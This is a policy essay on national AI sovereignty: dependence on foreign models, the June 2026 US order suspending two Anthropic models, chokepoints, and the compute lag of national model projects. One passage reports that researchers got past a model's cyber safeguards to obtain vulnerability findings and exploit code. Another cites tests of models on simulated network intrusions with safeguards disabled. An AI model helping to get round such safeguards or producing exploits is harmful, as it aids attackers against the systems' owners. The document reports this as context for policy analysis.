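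**Slowly changing specification.** GPS errors in ordinary use fell from around 10 meters in 2000 to about 5 meters in 2016, an improvement of roughly 4 percent a year. At that rate, Galileo's eight-year delay meant it had to be 1.04⁸, or about 1.4, times as good as first planned to keep pace with GPS. If GPS had improved by 40 percent a year, Galileo would have had to be nearly 15 times as good. Payments change slowly too, because once money arrives within seconds, there is little left to improve. The need itself has to change slowly, because a fixed standard can become a burden when people start to want something else, as Minitel's page format did when they wanted pictures. But a stable need is not enough. Ciphers with 128-bit keys are still widely used, but SEED became a nuisance because it required special software.

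**Compatibility with rivals** best explains why the satellite systems were adopted easily. A phone adds Galileo's signals to the others without its owner having to do anything. UPI and Pix are compatible with their rivals only in the sense that people can keep using cards and cash, since neither system can pay a shop that accepts only cards. TD-SCDMA and WIPI were much less compatible, because customers who used them had to give up another network or a foreign phone. But compatibility is not enough when people have to choose a system each time they use it, because it then also needs some advantage of its own. The search engines Jike and Sputnik were free, worked in any browser and could be used alongside Google or Baidu, yet hardly anyone used them.

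UPI is the best example of a public core with private services, because it grew quickly once private apps competed to bring in customers. Pix also fits. Galileo fits loosely, with public satellites and private receivers, and the failed talks of 2007 suggest that nobody else would have paid for the core. Minitel divided the work in much the same way and also grew fast, so the arrangement seems to help a system gain users more than keep them. It also isn't essential to lasting, since the card networks Visa and Mastercard have run for decades with private cores.

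Fear of losing GPS gave China a reason to keep paying for BeiDou for more than two decades, and it helped Galileo survive the loss of its investors. A threat like this can persuade a government to keep funding a national system, but it gives ordinary users no reason to prefer that system. Fear of being cut off had little to do with UPI or Pix, whose designers mainly wanted cheaper and more convenient payments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses the withdrawal of two American AI models in June 2026 to show that suppliers do cut customers off. But being cut off does not guarantee a good result, as shown by Plan Calcul and SEED, which American export restrictions helped bring about.

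Fear of depending on a foreign system does not guarantee that a state will keep its own in good order, as India's regional satellite navigation system, NavIC, shows. Many Indians believe that the United States refused to give their army GPS data during the 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan, and the government cites strategic independence as a reason for NavIC. Yet atomic clocks failed on several of the satellites, replacements came late, and by mid-2025 only four could still provide positions, the minimum that a receiver needs. UPI, India's instant payment system, was not built out of such fear, and it was then handling more than 600 million payments a day.

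## Dependence on foreign AI and what control of it means

India sets the rules for UPI and Indian banks own its network, yet two apps under American control carry most of the payments. Whether that makes UPI a sovereign system depends on which kind of control one has in mind. The same goes for AI, where governments use "sovereignty" for at least four different things:

1. Legal authority over use: the state can decide who may use a system within its borders and for what purpose, and can enforce the decision.
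2. Continued operation: the system keeps running if a foreign supplier, or the supplier's government, withdraws.
3. Ability to build a replacement: the country has the people, equipment and money to make an equivalent in time for it to be useful.
4. Ownership: a national company or public body owns the system.

A ministry that rents a foreign chatbot has the legal authority to forbid its staff to type secrets into it, but it loses the service if the supplier withdraws it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that countries in this position may stay formally sovereign while losing practical control of the systems their defense, health services and industry rely on.

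A government can have control in one of the four senses and lack it in another, as two common choices show. Some governments own and run a data center at home but fill it with American accelerators. Some ministries download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

| | Domestic data center with American chips | Downloaded Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority over use | Yes | Yes, within the terms of the license |
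| Continued operation | Yes, for years, but without new chips | Yes, but perhaps without new versions |
| Ability to build a replacement | No, for almost every country | Only with enough compute and skill to train a similar model |
| Ownership | The machines, but not the chip designs or much of the software | One copy, while the developer keeps its rights in the model |

The data center could keep running under a ban on new American chips, because an installed accelerator does not normally need its maker's permission to work. If 5 percent of the accelerators failed each year and the government couldn't replace them, 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, would still work after four years, which is enough to keep most services going. But the country would have little hope of training a frontier model there. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each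 year, or between 16 and 150 over four years.

A country has less control over a data center if an American company runs it. Oracle operates Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, for example, and if it had to leave, Abu Dhabi would lose Oracle's staff and software support. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) points out that the CLOUD Act, a US law, lets US authorities compel a company under US jurisdiction to hand over records it controls, wherever it stores them. Customers can limit what the company is able to hand over by encrypting their data and keeping the keys, but this doesn't remove the authorities' legal power.

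The ministry would keep its copy of the Chinese model whatever happened to the developer, but it had no say in how the developer trained the model, and fine-tuning changes only part of the model's behavior. The ministry may not be able to train an equivalent, but it could download a different model, which is usually a more practical replacement.

Ito (2026), in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, argues that having such choices matters more than owning the technology. Ito co-founded Sakana AI, a Japanese developer that sells an alternative to American models, and so has a commercial interest in the question. The argument is still sound, because a government with three suppliers can lose any one of them and carry on, even if it owns none of the technology. Owning every chip in its data center would not guarantee that anyone would sell it more.

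### The order of June 12, 2026

Until the summer of 2026, suddenly losing access to a frontier model was a mostly hypothetical danger. On June 9, the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

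| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | An executive order sets up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the US government before new frontier models come out |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic receives an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, and disables both for everyone |
| June 26 | The government exempts certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, but only for Mythos 5 |
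| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license before any foreign national could use the models, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

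The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Using this method, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others can check. To get the controls lifted, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. It also promised the government wider access to future models before their release.

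Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department was stretching both:

- It had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
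- It treated use over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power.
- It used a rule about particular countries to justify a license requirement for every foreign person in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The case was still pending when the government lifted the controls. The weakness of the government's legal case did little to help foreign customers, because Anthropic obeyed within hours, sooner than any court would have ruled. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic had shown the government the model before release and worked with it on the risks, and questions how voluntary the new review process is.

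The episode shows the government's power more clearly than the harm a cut-off can do. Customers had had Fable 5 for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it, and most could return to Opus 4.8. It also isn't clear that Washington wanted to keep the technology from its allies. Grimm, in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, infers from early reports that officials wanted to take the model down for everyone and that export controls were the easiest way to do it. If so, allied governments were not the target, though a Canadian hospital or a German bank would have lost the service whatever the intent.

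### Reactions abroad and in Washington

Allied politicians mostly treated the order as a warning. Two days after it, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the shutdown as something that can happen when countries rely too much on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called it a wake-up call, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026). Politicians who agree on very little else called for AI sovereignty. They included Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for president of France, Jordan Bardella of the French far right, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

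The order reportedly also applied to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. The institute had been evaluating the models for dangerous abilities, so the order may have interrupted an ally's security testing, although it was meant to improve security.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, an analysis for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) interpret three launches as competitors' responses to the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. Large models take much longer than a few days to train, so the order can at most have influenced the timing and advertising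 of these launches.

Washington did not return to the earlier arrangement after June. On the day of the exemptions, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was under such restrictions. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system whose rules the administration had not published. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. An allied government planning its cyber defense therefore knew that Washington might restrict the next model but did not know on what terms.

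### Farrell and Newman on chokepoints

The best-known account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They start with how economic networks grow. A bank joining an international network wants to reach as many others as possible, so it connects where they already are. Over the years, most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub gains two powers.

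Farrell and Newman describe two powers a government can gain from control of a hub. They call the first the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which a guard can watch every cell. The government can see what passes through the hub, as the US Treasury did after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it obtained records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. The second is the chokepoint effect, the power to cut others off. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union, which made it very hard for Iran to receive payment for its oil.

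A government can use these powers only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and has institutions that can give the hub orders. The United States has both in AI. According to CNAS, it and China hold 90 percent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI, and companies in those two countries have made nearly all the top-ranked models. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) calls the result the "N-2 problem", because if sovereignty means producing the technology, all but two of the world's N states lack it. The panopticon effect is also possible. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and US authorities can demand records that a company holds.

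But a hosted AI model is a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT. An Iranian bank cut off from SWIFT couldn't just join another network, because the banks it wanted to pay were on SWIFT. Someone who loses access to Fable 5 can switch to another model without persuading anyone else to switch. Advanced chips are a stronger chokepoint, because very few companies can make them and American rules cover some semiconductor equipment that foreign firms make with American technology.

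Using a chokepoint heavily can also weaken it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. As the list of controlled goods grew, the rules became harder to enforce and members had more reason not to comply, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The June order affected allies, who are freer than the Soviet Union was to turn to other suppliers. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects much of the world to shift somewhat toward Chinese open-weight models as a result, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

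### The argument for national capability

The case for building AI at home has four premises:

1. AI is essential, so losing it would be costly.
2. Access to foreign AI is revocable.
3. The alternatives are inadequate.
4. Domestic capacity would remove the risk.

Each premise corresponds to something a government could in principle estimate. Let V be the daily loss if a country had no AI of the kind in question, p the yearly chance of a cut-off, and D its length in days. Let f be the share of the loss that existing alternatives would prevent, and r the share of the remaining loss that domestic capacity would prevent. The value of domestic capacity as insurance is then

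p × D × V × (1 − f) × r per year.

If any of the premises is badly wrong, one of these factors is close to zero and so is the value of the insurance.

The first premise is most convincing in cyber defense. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British government tests in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. If attackers have such models, defenders will want models at least as good. But most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which organizations can fix without AI, so Woodward and Rogoyski see the danger as prospective rather than immediate. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* separates uses that need frontier AI from those for which "good enough" AI will do. Summarizing letters for a tax office falls in the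 second group. The premise is therefore true of some uses, and a government would have to identify them before deciding how much protection to buy.

The second premise is hard to deny after June, but how long a cut-off could last is disputed. Dezernat Zukunft, a German economic policy institute, argues in *Europe's AI strategy* that American AI companies need European customers and that Washington cannot simply shut Europe out, but can at most delay the release of the most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) adds that the industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of profiting from the best models, which it can do only if the government lets companies sell them. The quick end to the controls fits this argument. Yet Anthropic obeyed the order, although it disagreed with it and lost business. Companies that need revenue have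 a reason to lobby their government, but they still can't sell models that the government has forbidden them to sell.

The objection thus lowers D more than p. A long embargo on a whole continent would badly damage American companies, but short interruptions and delayed releases hurt them much less. Such interruptions and delays may also become more frequent. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research center, told Axios in June that users would now expect officials to see future models from OpenAI and Google as serious security risks too.

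Open-weight models are the main objection to the third premise. They were already useful in June. Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, estimated after trying GLM-5.2 on coding tasks that it was five to six months behind Fable and Mythos. That is one user's impression, but a government test in July found a gap of a similar kind. Woodward and Rogoyski report how Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had promised to publish the weights, did on a simulated company network with 32 steps from entry to full control:

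| | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from those models. The difference would hardly matter for most office work, but it could matter a great deal for a team trying to find flaws before an attacker does.

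Graylin and Rosenwasser offer different evidence that open weights are good enough. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. This shows that many developers chose them freely, but OpenRouter's customers like to compare models and prices. The figures also exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the Chinese models' share of the whole market must be lower.

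Access to new open-weight models is less secure than access to copies already downloaded. Export controls do little to restrict published weights, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that they can work only at the right chokepoints. But a government could still forbid its companies to publish their next model. By the fall, this possibility was under debate. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines what it would mean for AI sovereignty, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, considers what form a ban would take and whether it could be enforced. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, f would shrink a little every month as the downloaded models aged.

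The fourth premise is the weakest, because most national projects rely on foreign technology themselves. CNAS's figures, which run to June 2026, show how much:

- More than three-fifths of the projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. That is about half of all projects.
- Nvidia supplies accelerators to 45 percent of infrastructure projects.
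- Of the 25 model projects that name the base model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama. Three-fifths of the foreign base models are American.
- Chinese base models or technical help appear in projects in six countries: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

About half of the projects added since January disclose no foreign partner, but this does not necessarily mean that independence is growing, because a project can leave its suppliers out of its documents. Several entries, including the University of Cape Town's planned computing center, do not name their accelerators, so Nvidia's real share is probably above 45 percent.

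CNAS concludes that building a national data center to escape American cloud companies only moves the dependence to another layer of American technology. That is true, but CNAS overlooks how much the speed of a cut-off matters. Domestic capacity does not remove the risk, but it can make the loss gradual. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in an evening, whereas a country that loses access to new accelerators keeps the ones it has and can spend several years looking for another supplier or waiting for policy to change. A country that has built its model on Llama would have similar time if Meta stopped publishing new versions.

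The value of domestic AI capacity depends heavily on how long a cut-off from foreign AI lasts. Suppose a hypothetical country would lose $10 million a day without AI and faces a one-in-five chance of a cut-off each year. Alternatives would prevent 80 percent of the loss, and domestic capacity would prevent half of the rest.

- If the cut-off lasts 19 days, as it did for Fable 5, the insurance is worth 0.2 × 19 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = $3.8 million a year.
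- If it lasts a whole year, the insurance is worth 0.2 × 365 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = $73 million a year.

A national program costing $50 million a year would protect a country well against a long embargo but poorly against another interruption like the one in June. Nobody can estimate the chance of either from a single case. This comparison also leaves out bargaining power, since a government with a substitute is harder to threaten even if nobody ever cuts off its access.

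### Managed interdependence

Many analysts therefore advise governments to choose their dependencies instead of trying to end them, an approach Tanner and colleagues call managed interdependence. A government identifies which foreign suppliers it relies on at each layer, spends its money where a sudden loss would do the most harm, and relies on partners for the rest. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also starts from the premise that self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries, and emphasizes agency, the ability to make real choices while depending on others.

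A weakness of managed interdependence as an idea is that nearly any purchase can pass for it. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found that products sold as "sovereign" often rearrange a customer's dependence on large foreign companies without ending it. Smaller firms also build most of their "sovereign" products on foreign technology. Buyers need to know which of the four kinds of control a product provides, and they can't learn this from the label alone.

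Since 2025 the American government has promoted packages of American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" AI. Chavez, writing four months before the June order, points out that these packages give partners control over how they set up and use a system, but don't guarantee uninterrupted access or the right to keep operating if the relationship ends. He suggests clearer terms on when Washington may suspend service, and rights to move to another supplier.

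Of these, the right to move is probably worth more. A government that believes it faces a security emergency may override its promises, and the customers who lost Fable 5 had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They recommend combining negotiated guarantees with domestic inference capacity, open-weight models in reserve, and facilities shared by several countries.

Partners can also make a cut-off more damaging to the United States. Dezernat Zukunft argues that Europe's strength lies in hardware, above all in the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is their only commercial maker, so American chip designers depend on Europe too. This gives Europe some leverage in a long dispute, but it would not have helped a European customer on the evening of June 12, because halting sales of the machines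 takes months or years to reduce the supply of chips. In the meantime, the Netherlands would lose one of its most valuable exports.

In a sudden cut-off, a working fallback matters more than leverage. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies in June to find every internal tool that called the two models, directly or through other suppliers' software, and to check any substitute against their own rules before switching. Many companies were listing these tools for the first time after they had lost the service. A ministry could do the same work in advance, and run its important services on the substitute for a day or two each year to see which fail.

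## National AI models: capability, cost and use

A ministry that wants a backup in case it loses access to a foreign model can choose from several dozen government-backed models. Almost all are less capable than frontier models. They also differ in how much they rely on foreign work, because some developers train their models from scratch and others further train an American or Chinese one.

### From scratch or from a base

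A developer can train a model from scratch, starting with random weights, or fine-tune a base model, for which another company has already done most of the computing. Many national projects train a base model on billions more words in the national language before the final tuning. The resulting model can be fluent in a language that the original handled badly, but most of its abilities still come from the original.

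Singapore has tried both. AI Singapore, a government-funded research program, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch in 2023. The larger one had 7 billion parameters and learned from about a trillion tokens. In 2024 the program switched to Meta's Llama 3, whose smallest version had 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

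- 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 4 × 10²² operations for the Singaporean model, and
- 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 7 × 10²³ for Meta's.

The switch therefore gave Singapore about 17 times as much training compute at no charge. SEA-LION later moved to Google's Gemma 2 and then Gemma 3, and at the end of 2025 AI Singapore added a version that uses Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore had to repeat the adaptation with each change, but switching cost little because it kept what would have been expensive to replace: its staff, its tests and its texts in Thai, Vietnamese and other languages.

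Other governments have also mostly built on existing models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 40 model projects that had disclosed their method by January 2026. Of these, 19 used an existing base, 17 trained from scratch and 4 did both. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE and Greece's Krikri all started from Llama. Training from scratch is becoming more common, and CNAS estimates that it accounted for about 40 percent of model projects by mid-2026. CNAS also gives a count of 21 from-scratch projects out of about 63, or a third, but the higher figure may include projects that do both. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

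Switzerland's Apertus shows what the extra work can achieve. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the tools to reconstruct the training data, and they excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. A Swiss hospital can therefore find out what Apertus was trained on, which it can't do with Llama. Training the larger version on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a large amount of computation for a public project.

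India moved in the opposite direction from Singapore, from adapting a foreign model to training its own. In May 2025 the Bengaluru company Sarvam released a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and critics asked what was Indian about it. By then the government had already chosen Sarvam to train a model from scratch on publicly subsidized accelerators. Sarvam presented the resulting models, the largest of which has 105 billion parameters, at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. BharatGen, a group of universities under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented its 17-billion-parameter Param2 at the same event. The government had promised BharatGen 9.9 billion rupees (more than $100 million), with a trillion-parameter model as the eventual goal. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that American firms supplied all 38,000 accelerators in the government's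 computing program, so even the models trained from scratch relied on American hardware.

### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea required teams to train their models from scratch to receive government support. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It offered them AI accelerators, data and help with hiring, and planned to drop one team every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily. The goal was a model that performed about 95 percent as well as the world's leading models.

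The first round turned into a dispute over what "from scratch" means. The head of another company, Sionic AI, accused Upstage of starting from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air, because one small group of weights had almost the same direction in both models. Upstage opened its training records to outside engineers. Other researchers showed that these weights, which only rescale signals between layers, are much the same in many unrelated models, and the accuser apologized.

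The ministry treated Naver more severely, disqualifying it in January 2026. Naver's model processed images and sound through encoders, components that turn pictures or audio into numbers the language model can use, and Naver had taken these from existing open models. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the ministry allowed teams to use open-source tools and study an open model's design, but required them to reset the weights and train them again on their own data, which Naver had not done. NC AI was eliminated in the same round.

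The ruling is hard to justify as protection against losing access to foreign technology, because the encoders carried no license restrictions and nobody abroad could have taken back Naver's copies. It makes more sense if the aim was to teach Korean engineers to build every part themselves, since a team that downloads an encoder doesn't learn how to train one. But it also removed Naver, one of the country's most experienced AI developers, from the contest, and the company did not appeal or apply again.

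Another startup, Motif Technologies, took the vacant place. By the second round, its Motif 3 had the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests. Motif 3 scored 47. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives scores of 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry eliminated Motif in August. The averages below come from *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026), and Motif's scores come from *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han, 2026).

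| | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 27.1 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 14.1 |
| Total | 100 | 68.9 | 65.8 |

The index supplied only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage on the index was worth 2.5 points in the total. Motif lost more than that to Upstage in the users' scores. It objected and asked for the detailed scores, but in October the third round still included only the same three surviving teams.

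Giving so much weight to usefulness was reasonable, because a high benchmark score doesn't help a country if nobody wants the model. The ministry's way of measuring usefulness was weaker. In the first round, 49 AI professionals tried websites that the teams had built for the test. In the second, 185 members of the public also took part and awarded 10 of the 25 user points, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Test panelists can say which model they like, but they aren't paying for it or giving up ChatGPT to use it.

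### What A.X K1 took to train

SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, is one of the few national models with enough published detail to estimate its cost. The earlier figure of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for its main stage of training is based on two operations per active parameter per token to produce an answer and four to work out how to correct the weights. A.X K1 is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through a few of its many specialized parts, so only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters are active for any one token. Apertus has about a seventh as many parameters but needed three times as much compute, because all of its parameters are active for every token.

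How much this costs depends on what one counts. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could buy the equipment for a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations for $8 million to $14 million, assuming that the accelerators achieve 55 percent of their maximum speed. According to CNAS's figures, the Nvidia H200s used for A.X K1 achieved only 10 to 16 percent. SK Telecom's 1,024 to 1,536 accelerators would cost $44 million to $66 million at the prices the paper uses for the slightly older H100, which are $33,000 each plus 30 percent for the rest of the system.

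SK Telecom kept the machines after training. If they last four years, the 73 days of training used up about 5 percent of their life, worth $2 million to $3 million. The full cost of the model lies between that amount and the price of the machines, and well above the lower figure, because the company also paid for electricity, salaries, data and failed experiments. For comparison, the ministry's spending for each team covers six months' use of about 1,000 newer accelerators, which it values at 40 billion won, or $30 million.

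Leading developers no longer say how much compute they use to train their models. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, 250 times as much as for A.X K1, which came out five months after Grok 4's release in July 2025. If the leaders' compute has since grown by a factor of 2.4 to 4 a year, a frontier model of late 2026 took roughly 1.6 to 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations, or 800 to 1,600 times as much as A.X K1. These figures are guesses, but even an error by a factor of three would leave a very large gap.

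### How far behind a flat budget leaves a country

A ratio of 1,000 sounds hopeless, but it exaggerates the difference in ability, because later developers can use better methods. A simple model turns the ratio into years. Suppose the leaders multiply their compute by g every year, and better methods multiply the value of everyone's compute by a. The leaders' effective compute then grows by ga a year. A rival that trains a new model every year with the same compute, 1/R of what the leaders have today, improves only by a. After t years its newest model matches one that the leaders had L years earlier, where

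(ga)^(t − L) = a^t ÷ R.

Taking logarithms gives

L = ln R ÷ ln(ga) + t × ln g ÷ ln(ga).

The first term is today's lag, and the second is how much it has grown by year t. With R = 50, g = 2.4 and a = 2.8, the lag is 3.91 ÷ 1.91, or about 2 years, and it grows by 0.46 years each year.

The value for *a* comes from an Epoch AI estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. The 2.4 is an estimate of growth in training cost, for which Woodward and Rogoyski give a range of 2 to 3.5. Compute has grown faster than cost, by a factor of 4 or 5 a year, partly because a dollar buys more of it each year. Cost is the better measure for a country with a flat budget, since its dollars also buy more compute each year. The value for *a* should then include the gain from cheaper chips, which raises it to about 3.9 if the chips improve by 40 percent a year.

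| Comparison | R | g | a | Lag today (years) | Growth in the lag per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.46 |
| A.X K1 and Grok 4 | 250 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| A run of A.X K1's size and a late-2026 frontier model | 1,000 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.46 |
| The same, counting cheaper chips | 1,000 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.39 |
| The same, with compute growth instead of cost growth | 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.59 |

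A twentyfold increase in R adds less than two years to the lag, so the conclusion is fairly insensitive to bad guesses about secret training runs. In the last row, faster growth by the leaders makes today's lag shorter, because they were at the rival's level more recently, but it also means they pull away faster.

On these inputs, a national developer with A.X K1's compute is about three years behind the leaders and falls another five to seven months behind each year. To keep the lag constant, it would have to raise its budget as fast as the leaders do, by a factor of 2.4 a year. A team whose accelerators cost $60 million a year would need 2.4⁵ ≈ 80 times as much after five years, or $4.8 billion a year.

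The Korean ministry's reports don't fit neatly with the model's prediction that the gap between Korean AI models and the world's best should widen. In August the ministry said the gap had narrowed since the first round. It has an interest in saying so, and test scores bunch together as AI models approach the maximum. But the gap may also have narrowed because the teams' computing budgets grew. The ministry raised each team's allowance from about 768 accelerators to 1,000, and SK Telecom's second model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters. New developers may also improve faster for a while as they stop making beginners' mistakes.

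Even so, by the autumn the government had stopped believing that the contest would produce a frontier model. Officials blamed the speed of progress abroad, especially after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The ministry is now preparing a separate "frontier AI" program with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, made up of 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin accelerators and 800 billion for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The state would invest in return for shares instead of giving grants, and companies would have to contribute money too. One opposition lawmaker put the companies' share of the funding at 11 trillion won and warned that it could burden them (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*).

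Expanding from 1,000 to 10,000 accelerators would cut R by a factor of ten and the lag by ln 10 ÷ ln(2.4 × 2.8), or 1.2 years. If Korea then stopped expanding, the leaders would regain their earlier lead in just over two and a half years. The new accelerators are also faster, but the leaders are buying them too. A single large investment can therefore narrow the gap for a time, but a country would need to make another every few years to stay close.

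The older contest continues alongside the frontier program. The ministry expects to choose the contest's two finalists in February 2027. It plans to select the companies for the frontier program in the same month, and that program is due to start in March. The finalists can join it or adapt their models to particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the contest and the program can coexist, because companies and public bodies would probably use the frontier model if it succeeded. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the contest was also meant to produce a frontier model, and wants the government to say exactly what the new program is for.

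### What open weights change

The lag model assumes that a country has to train its own models, which isn't true of a country that can download a recent one. That country's lag is the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one, plus the time it takes to adapt the download. This lag does not depend on R. If the first part is six months and the second three, the total is nine months, whether the country has a fiftieth of the leaders' compute or a thousandth. A flat budget doesn't make the lag grow either, as long as someone keeps publishing open-weight models.

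Open publication also helps developers that train models from scratch. A.X K1 uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in detail when it released its own models. DeepSeek developed methods like this through extensive experimentation, most of which SK Telecom did not have to repeat. A rival would therefore fall behind much faster if the leading open developers stopped publishing.

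The strongest downloadable models still need expensive machines to run. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H200 GPU holds about 140 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill ten of them. A ministry with one small server has to choose a smaller model and accept a longer lag.

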